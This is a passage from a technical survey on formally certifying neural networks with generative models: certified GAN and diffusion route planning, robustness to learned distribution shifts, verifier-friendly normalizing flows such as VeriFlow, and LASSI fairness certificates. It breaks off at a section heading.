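Bound propagation can also certify the generator alone, with a requirement on its output in place of the classifier. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, do this for models that generate routes, such as through a maze or across a road junction. A requirement might be to always keep a safe distance from every wall, or to eventually reach the goal. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for such conditions, and translate it into extra layers that output 1 if the route meets it and 0 if not.

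Their algorithm looks for latent boxes in which every code gives an acceptable route:

1. Draw a random code and improve it by gradient ascent on a score that measures how comfortably the route meets the requirement.
2. Put a box around the result, reaching 0.01 in each direction, and use CROWN to prove that the output is 1 throughout the box.
3. Enlarge the box by 0.005 in each direction and repeat the proof, stopping when it fails or the box would overlap another one.
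4. Start again from a new random code, up to 20 times for a GAN.

The generator then draws its codes only from the certified boxes, in proportion to their original probabilities, and needs no retraining. Interval bounds were too loose to be useful here, so the method depends on the linear bounds.

Across four tasks, between 8% and 47% of the original GAN's routes met the requirement, even though every training route did in tasks such as the maze. Steering by gradient ascent alone raised the share to between 72% and 100%. With certified boxes, every route meets the requirement by construction, and drawing 200 such routes takes about half a second, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient method.

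The certified generator is safe partly because it draws from a much smaller set of latent codes. The maze GAN has 24 latent coordinates, and even a box extending one standard deviation either side of the origin in each would contain only about 0.01% of the original codes. Giacomarra and colleagues show that the certified routes are about as probable under the original model as ordinary ones, but this doesn't measure how many kinds of route have been lost. Each guarantee also covers only one starting position, so a new position needs new proofs.

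### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and applies the same network many times, removing a little noise at each step. For a verifier, these steps form one very deep network, in which the error in the bounds from each step feeds into the next. Many samplers also add fresh noise at every step, and the latent set would have to include all of it. The starting noise has the same dimension as the output, as in a normalizing flow, which rules out splitting every coordinate when the output is an image.

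Giacomarra and colleagues certified small diffusion models by limiting each of these difficulties. They used six steps, a deterministic sampler that adds no noise after the start, and short routes with about 30 latent coordinates. One proof still took around 120 minutes, compared with two minutes for a GAN. At that rate, growing one box from 0.01 to 0.05 takes nine proofs and about 18 hours. They found certified boxes for three tasks but could not attempt the fourth, a drone flying over a city in three dimensions.

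Their method would need enormous improvements to work on a diffusion model that makes realistic pictures. Statistical guarantees are more practical, and ProTIP provides them for text-to-image diffusion models. NNV also includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of outputs to set a range that new outputs will fall into with a stated probability. This method scales to larger networks than NNV's exact and bounding methods.

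## Can a classifier be certified against shifts learned from data?

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier learned from and the images it is used on, such as a change in weather or lighting. Wu and colleagues showed that a verifier can certify small classifiers against shifts that a generative model learned from examples. Their certificates are deterministic, but they cover only small latent sets and small images. The shifts were also simulated with image-processing code rather than photographed.

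### Learning a shift from pairs of images

The training data are pairs that consist of a clean image $x$ and a shifted version $\tilde x$ of the same image. Wu and colleagues take their recipe from Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, who train a conditional VAE made of three networks:

- The encoder sees both images and outputs a distribution over latent codes, with mean $\mu(x, \tilde x)$ and spread $\sigma(x, \tilde x)$.
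- The decoder $G$ receives the clean image and a code $c$ drawn from that distribution, and tries to reproduce the shifted image.
- The prior network sees only the clean image. It outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a spread $\sigma(x)$, which predict the codes that shifted versions of this image will have.

Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\|G(x, c) - \tilde x\|^2 + \beta\,\text{KL},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior network's, and $\beta$ is a weight. The decoder already has the clean image, and the second term penalises any information in the code that the clean image does not predict. The code therefore tends to describe only the shift, for example how thick the fog is. This doesn't take many pairs per image. In Wong and Kolter's tests on digits that they rotated, rescaled and moved, one altered copy of each digit worked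 about as well as an unlimited supply.

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The perturbation set is

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta \,\},$$

where $z$ multiplies $\sigma(x)$ coordinate by coordinate.

The centre of this set, $z = 0$, is roughly the average code of the shifted versions of $x$, so the clean image may be outside the set. For sheared digits, Wu and colleagues trained with shear strengths from 0.2 to 1.0, so the generator never had an unsheared digit as its target. A certificate with a small $\delta$ therefore covers a moderate shear and slight variations on it, rather than every shear from zero upwards.

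### What δ measures

The same $\delta$ can allow very different changes. If one coordinate of $\sigma(x)$ is 0.5 for one digit and 2 for another, then $\delta = 0.1$ lets the code move by 0.05 for the first digit and 0.2 for the second. The same step in the code may also change the picture a lot with one decoder and hardly at all with another. Wu and colleagues tested one digit classifier with two shear generators. The average certified $\delta$ was 0.157 with the generator that had 200 hidden units and 0.118 with the one that had 400.

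Wong and Kolter choose the radius from data. For each pair in a held-out set, they measure the distance between the encoder's mean and the prior network's, in units of the predicted spread, and use the largest distance as the radius. This gave radii of 14 for the altered digits, 28 for a mixture of blur, weather and digital corruptions on CIFAR-10, and 17 for changes in lighting. Wu and colleagues use $\delta$ between 0.05 and 0.5 in their benchmarks and do not report a radius computed from data. Their latent spaces have only eight coordinates, far fewer than Wong and Kolter's, so their values of $\delta$ are not directly comparable with Wong and Kolter's radii.

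The verifier accepts only linear conditions on its inputs, so the latent set is presumably a box in which each coordinate of $z$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A standard normal coordinate falls between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38% of the time, and all eight do so together about once in 2,200 draws. If all eight affect the picture, a certificate at $\delta = 0.5$ covers a tiny part of what the model can generate. But shear varies only in strength, so the generator may use just one coordinate for it. The certificate would then cover about 38% of the model's shears, or 8% at $\delta = 0.1$.

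### Refining the sigmoids

The generators end in one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Earlier verifiers computed simple bounds on each sigmoid once and could not tighten them if the proof failed. The error from these bounds may be small at one pixel, but the classifier's first layer adds up the errors from all the pixels.

Wu and colleagues tighten the bounds only where a failed proof shows that they are too loose. They adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique in formal verification, which works as follows:

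1. Compute the range of each sigmoid's input, and put one straight line above the curve and one below it.
2. Use Marabou, a solver that handles ReLUs exactly by splitting cases, to look for a latent code and a set of neuron values that respect these bounds and give a wrong answer. If there are none, the certificate holds.
3. If the solver finds some, compare each sigmoid's output in the solution with its true value. If they all match, the counterexample is genuine and the classifier fails.
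4. If some do not match, the counterexample is spurious. For those sigmoids, add a bound made of two straight pieces that meet on the curve, so that the false value is no longer allowed. Then return to step 2.

The first round adds at most 30 new bounds, and the limit doubles each round after that. Each round removes the spurious counterexample that prompted it, but others may remain, so the loop can run out of time.

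A two-pixel image shows one refinement. Write the sigmoid as $\rho(v) = 1/(1 + e^{-v})$, let the latent code $z$ vary between −1 and 1, and let the pixels and the margin be

$$p = \rho(2 + 2z), \qquad q = \rho(2 - 2z), \qquad m = q + \text{ReLU}(p - q) - 0.8.$$

The margin equals the brighter pixel's value minus 0.8. It is lowest at $z = 0$, where both pixels are $\rho(2) = 0.881$ and the margin is 0.081, so the classifier is always right.

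Both sigmoids have inputs between 0 and 4. On this range the curve bends downwards, so the line joining its ends, $(0,\ 0.5)$ and $(4,\ 0.982)$, lies below it:

$$\rho(v) \ge 0.5 + 0.1205\,v.$$

At $v = 2$ this line only guarantees 0.741. The solver can therefore return $z = 0$ with $p = q = 0.741$, which gives a margin of −0.059. The true value of both pixels is 0.881, so this counterexample is spurious. The refinement adds the following lower bound to both sigmoids:

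$$\rho(v) \ge \begin{cases} 0.881 + 0.190\,(v - 2) & \text{if } v \le 2,\\ 0.881 + 0.051\,(v - 2) & \text{if } v > 2. \end{cases}$$

For every $z$, at least one of the two inputs is 2 or more, so at least one pixel is 0.881 or brighter. The margin is therefore at least 0.081 everywhere, and the solver finds no further counterexample.

A single straight line could not have removed the false value, because the point $(2,\ 0.741)$ lies on the line between two points of the curve. Any straight bound that keeps the whole curve also keeps that point. The two-piece bound removes it, but the solver then has to treat inputs below 2 and above 2 as separate cases, as it does with a ReLU. Adding such bounds to every sigmoid would create far too many cases. When Wu and colleagues did this for the simplest digit networks, the average certified $\delta$ was 0.137, compared with 0.157 when they added bounds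 only in response to counterexamples.

### How far the certificates reach

To measure the benefit, Wu and colleagues took the first 100 test images that each classifier got right and raised $\delta$ in steps of 0.02 until the proof failed or took more than 20 minutes. The table gives the average largest certified $\delta$ for one pair of networks on each dataset.

| Verifier | MNIST, shear | CIFAR-10, fog |
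|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.104 | 0.219 |
| Linear bounds on sigmoids, exact ReLUs | 0.139 | 0.273 |
| The same, with refined sigmoids | 0.157 | 0.287 |

Treating the ReLUs exactly helped more than refining the sigmoids. The refinement raised the average for all ten combinations of generator and classifier, but by only 0.006 to 0.018, less than one step of the search. It also took longer, averaging 84 seconds instead of 8 for the digit networks in the table. The gain is more useful than its size suggests if all eight latent coordinates matter, because making the sides of an eight-dimensional box 13% longer multiplies its volume by about 2.6.

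They then fixed $\delta$ and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images they could certify for each type of shift:

| Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
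| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to find the shifts a network handles worst and retrain it. The fall within a row is informative because the generator stays the same. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because each shift has its own generator, so a $\delta$ of 0.2 for rotation need not be comparable to a $\delta$ of 0.2 for brightness. The training rotations ran from −60 to 60 degrees, but the table does not show how many degrees each certificate covers.

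An image may be missing from these counts because it has a counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. For shear at $\delta = 0.5$, the verifier certified no images and ran for 136 seconds on average. If that average includes all 100 images, at most 11 can have reached the 20-minute limit, so most of the images probably have counterexamples.

The networks are very small. The largest digit classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers have two convolutional layers with three filters each, followed by a layer of 25 units. Code adapted from a public benchmark of image corruptions produced all the shifts. For rotation, shear, brightness and contrast, a verifier could use the formulas in that code directly, so the experiments on these four shifts test the method where a learned generator is not needed.

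### A doubt about soundness

Wu and colleagues also tested the refinement on ordinary pixel noise, using sigmoid networks from earlier papers. On a network with nine layers of 100 units, it raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96 out of 100. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, found that at least four of the 96 certificates must be false, because an attack succeeded on enough of the same images that at most 92 could be robust.

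The algorithm is provably sound, so the fault is presumably in the software or the experiment. The experiments on learned shifts started from different initial bounds, and Shi and colleagues report no errors in them. But those experiments use the same refinement procedure, so someone should check their certificates with another tool before anyone relies on them.

Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, splits the input range of a sigmoid in two and computes new linear bounds on each part. It takes the split point from a table, calculated in advance, of the points that give the tightest bounds, so it doesn't need a counterexample first. On the other three sigmoid networks in the comparison, it certified 71, 83 and 92 images, while Wu and colleagues had certified 65, 75 and 63. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN.

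### Training on generated shifts

Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training a digit classifier to withstand shear. The first was ordinary training. The second was invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which encourages a network to rely on features that predict the label equally well in different training environments. The third was adversarial training against pixel noise. The fourth was training on generated shifts, a method from earlier work by Robey, Hassani and Pappas that is described in another chapter of Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. In this experiment, it took ten gradient steps through the latent space to find shifted digits that the classifier handled badly, and then trained on those.

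| Training method | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, generated shears | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial (pixel noise) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| Generated shifts | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The certified percentages are out of the first 500 digits that each classifier got right. Wu and colleagues call the property they proved here "targeted" robustness, which normally means the proof rules out one chosen wrong answer instead of all nine.

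Training on generated shifts clearly did best, and it lowered accuracy on the original digits by less than one percentage point. The smaller differences are less reliable. In the earlier table, 76% of digits were certified against shear at $\delta = 0.1$ for an ordinarily trained classifier with the same layer sizes, compared with 62.4% here. That gap is larger than the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. IRM's sharp drop is also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues take it as evidence that accuracy on shifted images is a poor guide to robustness, but it could partly reflect a network that is harder to verify.

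The winning classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of generated images that the certificate covers. It might have learned peculiarities of the generator that real sheared digits lack. Wong and Kolter's experiments give mixed evidence on whether such training helps on images that no generator made. On CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted by code, a classifier trained on generated corruptions reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for one trained on the coded corruptions themselves. It also did better on three types of corruption that neither was trained on. On photographs taken under different lighting, however, a classifier trained on generated photographs reached only 41.5%, compared with 45.2% for one trained on the real photographs.

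### Photographed shifts and larger images

The lighting experiment is the closest of these to a real-world shift. Wong and Kolter used images of about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings, at a resolution of 125 by 187 pixels. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. They trained the conditional VAE on random pairs of photographs of the same scene because there is no "clean" lighting.

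They certified the labels with randomized smoothing in the latent space. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting. At a radius of 7.35, large enough to contain the codes of half the lightings in their held-out data, 12.4% of pixels had a certified correct label. Of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method certified 39.4% at the radius that contains half the corruptions, but none at the radius that contains three quarters.

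These percentages are low, but they are easier to interpret than Wu and colleagues' counts because the radius corresponds to a known share of observed shifts. Smoothing also works with much larger networks, but its guarantee is statistical and covers only the voting network, not the original classifier.

Later work has moved to driving scenes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* covers rain and fog, but only along a single latent line for each effect. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses VAEs trained on driving-simulator images with changes in brightness and motion blur.

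Suitable photographs are hard to collect. Wu and colleagues mention the cost of recording the same street view at different times of day. In the lighting collection, each scene stayed still while the light changed, but on a real street, the cars and pedestrians will have moved by the time fog arrives. A conditional VAE trained on such pairs would learn those movements as part of the shift.

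## What do invertible generators add?

If a generative model only roughly reconstructs a test photograph $x$ from its code $E(x)$, the photograph may lie outside the perturbation set around that code. The classifier could then be right on every image the proof covers and still misclassify the photograph. A normalizing flow avoids this because decoding $E(x)$ returns $x$ exactly, apart from rounding errors.

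Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) chose a flow for this reason in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*. They encoded CIFAR-10 training photographs with a flow called Glow, moved the codes slightly, and trained a classifier on the decoded images. The classifier reached 96.6% test accuracy, higher than with standard training. Altering the photographs with a VAE-GAN, a hybrid model that inverts only approximately, lowered the accuracy instead. Yüksel and colleagues suspect that the inexact encoding caused the drop, although the two generative models also differ in other ways.

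A flow can also cover ordinary pixel noise. A decoder with 32 latent coordinates produces only a 32-dimensional surface of images, and almost any noise moves a photograph off it. A flow has as many latent coordinates as the image has pixel values, so a ball of codes around $E(x)$ decodes to a solid region around $x$. If the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, a latent ball of radius $r$ contains the code of every image within $r/L$ of $x$, so a certificate over the latent ball also covers that smaller pixel ball.

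### Additive coupling layers

Unlike an affine coupling layer, an additive one shifts half of its input without scaling it. If the code is split into halves $z_a$ and $z_b$, the layer and its inverse are

$$x_a = z_a, \quad x_b = z_b + t(z_a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_a = x_a, \quad z_b = x_b - t(x_a).$$

The shift $t$ can be any neural network, because the inverse only has to recompute it. Further layers shift the other half or mix the coordinates first.

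The density that a flow assigns to an image comes from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(E(x))\;|\det J_E(x)|.$$

Here $p_Z$ is the density of the codes and $J_E(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which the code changes with each pixel. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the encoder scales a tiny volume around $x$. Density is probability per unit of volume, so if the encoder spreads a small patch of images over a large patch of codes, those images have a high density.

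Take a two-pixel image and two independent codes with the Laplace distribution, so that $p_Z(z) = \tfrac14 e^{-|z_1|-|z_2|}$. The generator shifts the second coordinate and then halves both:

$$x_1 = \tfrac12 z_1, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12\big(z_2 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1)\big).$$

The code $(1, -0.5)$ gives the image $(0.5, 0.75)$. Doubling the pixels gives $(1, 1.5)$, and subtracting $2\,\text{ReLU}(1) = 2$ from the second value recovers the code. The subtraction leaves areas unchanged and the doubling multiplies them by 4, so the density of the image is $4 \times \tfrac14 e^{-1.5} = 0.223$. The factor is 4 everywhere, so of any two images, the one whose code has the smaller $|z_1| + |z_2|$ has the higher density.

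Affine coupling layers do not preserve this order. Suppose a layer leaves $z_1$ unchanged and multiplies $z_2$ by 1 when $z_1 = 0$ but by 0.1 when $z_1 = 1$. The code $(0, 0)$ has density 0.25, and so does its image. The code $(1, 0)$ has a lower density, 0.092, but the layer shrinks the area around it to a tenth, so its image has density 0.92.

### VeriFlow

*VeriFlow*, which Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner first released in 2024 and published in revised form in 2026, presents a flow designed for use with verifiers. Each block applies an invertible linear map $A_i$, then an additive coupling layer $C_i$, then the inverse map $A_i^{-1}$. The matrix of $A_i$ is a product of two triangular matrices with no zeros on their diagonals, so it always has an inverse. For images, one small matrix mixes the channels in the same way at every pixel, because a full matrix for a 784-pixel digit would have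 over 600,000 entries.

ReLU networks compute the shifts, so the flow is piecewise linear and a solver such as Marabou can handle it exactly. An affine coupling layer is generally not piecewise linear, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

The volume changes of $A_i$ and $A_i^{-1}$ cancel, and the coupling layer does not change volume at all. A last linear map then multiplies every volume by the same factor. The determinant is therefore a constant $c$, and

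$$p_X(G(z)) = c\,p_Z(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

An image has density above some threshold $\tau$ exactly when its code has density above $\tau/c$. If the density of the codes depends only on their norm and falls as the norm grows, the codes above $\tau/c$ form a ball around the origin. Decoding this ball therefore gives the flow's most probable images, a set that would be very hard to describe in pixels.

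To cover a share $q$ of the flow's output, we need a ball that contains a random code with probability $q$. Its radius is the $q$-quantile of the norm $\|z\|$. Abu Zaid and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) or the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Linear inequalities can describe a ball in either norm, but not a Euclidean ball.

Suppose there are 100 independent Laplace codes of scale 1, one for each pixel of a 10-by-10 image. The absolute value of each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so their sum, $\|z\|_1$, follows a Gamma distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Its 1% and 99% quantiles are about 78 and 125. A proof for every code with $\|z\|_1 \le 125$ would therefore cover about 99% of what the flow generates.

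The corners of an $\ell_1$ ball lie far from typical codes. The ball of radius 78 contains the code with one coordinate equal to 78 and all the others zero, but the largest coordinate of a typical random code is only about 5. The generator has had no training near such a corner. Solvers tend to return extreme points as counterexamples, and the VeriFlow team found that codes like these often decode to images unlike the training data. They had more success with codes whose $\ell_1$ norm follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 2.7. The 1% radius is then 0.85, which is about 6 times the largest coordinate of a typical code from this distribution, compared with about 15 times for the earlier ball.

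### Digits instead of noise

The first VeriFlow experiments used MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, with a separate flow of three coupling layers for each digit. They tested whether a classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8. The solver's counterexamples looked like static when it could search all images, but like sevens and eights when it was restricted to the flow's 1% region. A developer can learn more from the realistic ones because a camera or scanner might produce something similar. But autoencoders give counterexamples of similar visual quality, so the flow's contribution here is control over the region's probability.

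The team then certified that classifiers with 1 to 15 layers label a set of generated zeros correctly. They compared Marabou with ERAN, a verifier they ran with zonotopes. Both finished within seconds, and their running times grew linearly with classifier depth, but Marabou was up to 70 times slower. The gap widened with larger latent sets, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN certified in 20 milliseconds.

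These proofs cover only part of the 1% region because the $\ell_1$ ball is not a zonotope. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a box and therefore a zonotope, but in the team's first attempts to use one, the flow had trouble fitting the data.

The 2026 paper moves to full-size digits and a more ambitious property. For a flow $G$ trained on zeros and a classifier $f$, the solver has to show that

$$f(x') = f(G(z)) \quad \text{whenever } \|z\|_1 \le r \text{ and } x' \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of } G(z).$$

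Abu Zaid and colleagues call this global robustness. One proof replaces a separate robustness proof for every zero in the region. With a flow of one coupling block and a two-layer classifier, Marabou completed the proof for $\epsilon = 0.001$ in 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate Marabou proofs. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the property was false, and finding a counterexample took about as long as 23 separate searches. MNIST has around 1,000 test images of each digit, and Abu Zaid and colleagues estimate that the single proof could take no longer than separate proofs for a fifth of them.

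They acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic. The verifier behaved erratically with several networks at once, so they replaced the intended region with a small box that contains less than 1% of it. The tolerance of 0.001 is also tiny. If $\epsilon$ limits the change in each pixel, this is about a quarter of one brightness level, so no two different 8-bit images are that close.

The property is also hard to satisfy, because it requires the whole region to have a single label. The region is connected, since it is the continuous image of a ball, so if the classifier's label never changes within $\epsilon$ of any image in the region, it cannot change anywhere in the region. One misclassified zero rules this out for every $\epsilon$, provided the region also contains a correctly classified zero. The classifier in this experiment had 91% accuracy over all digits, so a region with 99% of all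 zeros would quite possibly contain a misclassified one.

### Checking the region against real digits

An exact encoder makes it easy to check whether a certificate covers a given photograph. The photograph is encoded, and the norm of its code is compared with the certificate's radius. Doing this for a whole test set shows how well the flow's probabilities match real data.

For the digit zero, the share of real images within any given radius differed from the intended share by at most 3.75 percentage points, which is consistent with chance. The directions of the codes matched the intended distribution much less closely. If the flow had learned the distribution perfectly, each latent coordinate would be positive as often as negative, but only about half of the 784 coordinates passed a test for this. The codes also failed a test of whether they spread evenly over all directions.

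Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the region contains about the right share of real zeros, along with images that resemble none of the data. On their conference poster, they describe including these extra images as admissible for verification. This is right for proofs, since anything true of every image in the region is true of the real zeros inside it. But the extra images can make a proof fail even when the classifier is right on every real digit, and the counterexample may then be one of them.

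If the norms match less closely, the radius can be set from held-out photographs instead of the theoretical distribution. A certificate for the smallest ball that contains 99% of their codes covers 99% of those photographs. It is at least as strong as testing the classifier on them one by one, and it also covers infinitely many images in between.

### The size of the latent space

A latent set with 784 coordinates is impractical to split, so a verifier has to split on ReLUs instead, in both the flow and the classifier.

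A certificate can cover only a line from $E(x)$ along an attribute vector, as the fairness certificates built on Glow do, rather than vary every latent coordinate. This latent set is one-dimensional however large the image is, and it still includes the point that decodes to the exact photograph. ExactLine could handle such a line if the flow is piecewise linear, as VeriFlow is, and there is enough memory.

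### What a constant determinant rules out

A flow with a constant determinant can move and bend regions of latent space, but it cannot compress one region more than another. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, compare this to cutting the space into small cells of equal volume and rearranging them. At best, such a flow puts the densest latent cells where the data are densest, the next densest after them, and so on. Draxler and colleagues prove that it cannot reproduce some distributions, however large the network is. For example, if half of a dataset consists of nearly identical images and the other half of very varied ones, the normal distribution may not have the right mixture of dense and sparse cells.

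They also prove that the images have exactly as many separate density peaks as the codes, which is one if the codes follow a standard normal distribution. When they trained a constant-determinant flow on data in two clusters, it left a thin bridge of high density between the clusters.

This affects certificates because a single flow for both ones and sevens would put the two digits and everything between them in one connected region, where the classifier has to change its answer somewhere. Training one flow per digit avoids that, but sevens with and without a crossbar could still form two clusters.

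Draxler and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of the norm, as VeriFlow does, and using a distribution of codes with several peaks. With several peaks, the most probable codes would no longer form a single ball, so the verifier would need a more complicated latent set.

In practice the loss can be small. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2021), Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues trained both kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and measured the average number of bits each needs to encode one pixel value of a test image. The additive flow needed 3.55 bits and the affine flow 3.51. The difference is about 1%, though it adds up to roughly 120 bits over the 3,072 values in an image.

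*On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing the flows in several detectors of faulty industrial products with constant-determinant flows improved detection and made training more stable. But those flows model features from another network rather than pixels, so the result is only indirect evidence about generating images.

### When the inverse breaks down

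Rounding error can make a mathematically invertible flow non-invertible on a computer. Behrmann and colleagues give the example of an affine coupling layer that multiplies one coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Inverting each such layer multiplies the rounding error by 10. At the usual precision of about seven significant digits, the error is as large as the original coordinate after about eight layers.

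They found the same problem in a published Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They encoded and decoded 10,000 images from each of several other sources and counted how often the result contained infinite values:

| Images | Failed reconstructions |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% |
| Photographs of places | 24.9% |
| Textures | 37.0% |
| Small ImageNet photographs | 38.9% |
| Random noise | 100% |

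Flows can also fail to reconstruct images close to their training data. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the tiny amount of noise added to images during training and found versions of training images that were badly distorted when reconstructed.

VeriFlow uses additive layers, which are more stable than affine ones. Behrmann and colleagues prove that an additive layer has a fixed limit on how much it or its inverse can stretch distances, while an affine layer has no limit that holds everywhere. The limit for additive layers can still be large. In early experiments, the determinants of VeriFlow's linear maps also often exploded unless the team penalised extreme values during training.

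Encoding a test photograph, decoding it, and comparing the result with the original directly measures the reconstruction error. A proof of global robustness covers everything within $\epsilon$ of each decoded image, so it also covers the photograph if this error is less than $\epsilon$.

### Dense images and typical images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a flow can give higher density to images unlike its training data than to images like it. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Their Glow model, trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, scored 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 test images but only 2.39 on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher density to handwritten digits, at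 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing.

Constant-determinant flows had the same problem. In such a flow with normally distributed codes, images with higher density have codes closer to the origin. A ball around the origin large enough to contain the codes of most CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore also contain those of many house numbers, and a certificate over that ball would require the classifier to give the house numbers the same label as the animals or vehicles.

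Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues propose an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). The density of the codes is highest at the origin, but in high dimensions nearly all random codes fall far from it because there is much more volume there. With the 100 Laplace variables, 98% of codes have a norm between 78 and 125. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested images on their clothing model, an all-black image had the highest density, yet the model never generated one.

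The 1% region in the VeriFlow experiments contains the 1% of the flow's images with the highest density, which are not its most typical images. The 99% region mostly avoids this problem because it contains nearly everything the flow generates, but it still includes the centre. Requiring $78 \le \|z\|_1 \le 125$ would exclude the centre. Marabou could handle the lower limit by splitting cases, but methods based on a single convex set could not, because any convex set that contains the remaining region also contains the centre.

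Even the shell would not contain only realistic images, since it includes the corners of the $\ell_1$ ball. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also warns that typical sets are hard to define beyond simple cases such as independent coordinates. Moving to the latent space helps only if the codes of real images have the simple distribution that the flow assumes, and the failed direction tests for VeriFlow are evidence that they may not.

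An exact inverse makes it harder to keep unrealistic images out of the latent set. A small decoder cannot produce most of the nonsensical images that a screen could display, but a flow has a code for every one of them, including pure static, so only the choice of latent set can exclude them. Encoding a photograph exactly places it at the centre of a latent ball, but does not make the other images in the ball realistic. The training gains of Yüksel and colleagues suggest that small latent steps usually preserve what a picture shows, but a single unrecognisable image anywhere in the ball can be enough to make a certificate impossible.

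## Can a certificate show that similar people are treated alike?

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical condition. Their classifier $M$ gives each person a probability for every outcome, and a metric $d$ gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand. The classifier is individually fair if

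$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for every two people } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart their probabilities are. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants with nearly the same grades and test scores, so that $d = 0.01$. If one has a score of 0.9 for admission and the other 0.7, then $D = 0.2$ and the classifier is unfair.

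Peychev and colleagues use a yes-or-no version of individual fairness. For each face $x$, some set of faces counts as similar, and the classifier must give them all the same answer. Proving this takes a robustness certificate over an unusual set, and the hard part is describing that set. Pixel distance doesn't work, because two strangers in the same pose may be closer in pixel space than two images of one face with different skin tones. Their method, LASSI (latent space smoothing for individually fair representations), instead defines similar faces by a segment in the latent space of Glow, a normalizing flow.

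### From a photograph to a certificate

Take skin tone as the sensitive attribute and smiling as the property to predict. LASSI works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph with Glow, which gives a code $z = E(x)$.
2. Take the segment $z + t\,a$ with $|t| \le 1$, where $a$ is the difference between the average codes of faces with and without pale skin.
3. Feed codes to a network $R$, which turns each one into a list of 512 numbers called the representation.
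4. Use center smoothing to find a point $r$ and a distance $d_{cs}$, such that the smoothed representation of every face on the segment lies within $d_{cs}$ of $r$.
5. Use randomized smoothing to find a radius $d_{rs}$ around $r$ within which the smoothed classifier's answer is constant.
6. Issue a certificate if $d_{cs} < d_{rs}$.

The decoder is not in this list, although the certificate covers decoded faces. It can be left out because Glow is invertible, so encoding a decoded face returns the exact point on the segment that it came from. With a VAE, encoding the decoded face could return a point off the segment, where the proof would not apply.

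Training $R$ makes step 6 likely to succeed. For each face, the training procedure draws ten random points on the segment, finds the one whose representation is furthest from the original's, and penalises that distance. A network could minimise this penalty by ignoring its input, so the objective also rewards predicting the right label.

Peychev and colleagues divide the work between a "data producer", who trains $R$, and a "data consumer", who trains a classifier on the representations. The consumer does not need to train for fairness and only needs a classifier whose radius exceeds the producer's $d_{cs}$.

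### The two kinds of smoothing

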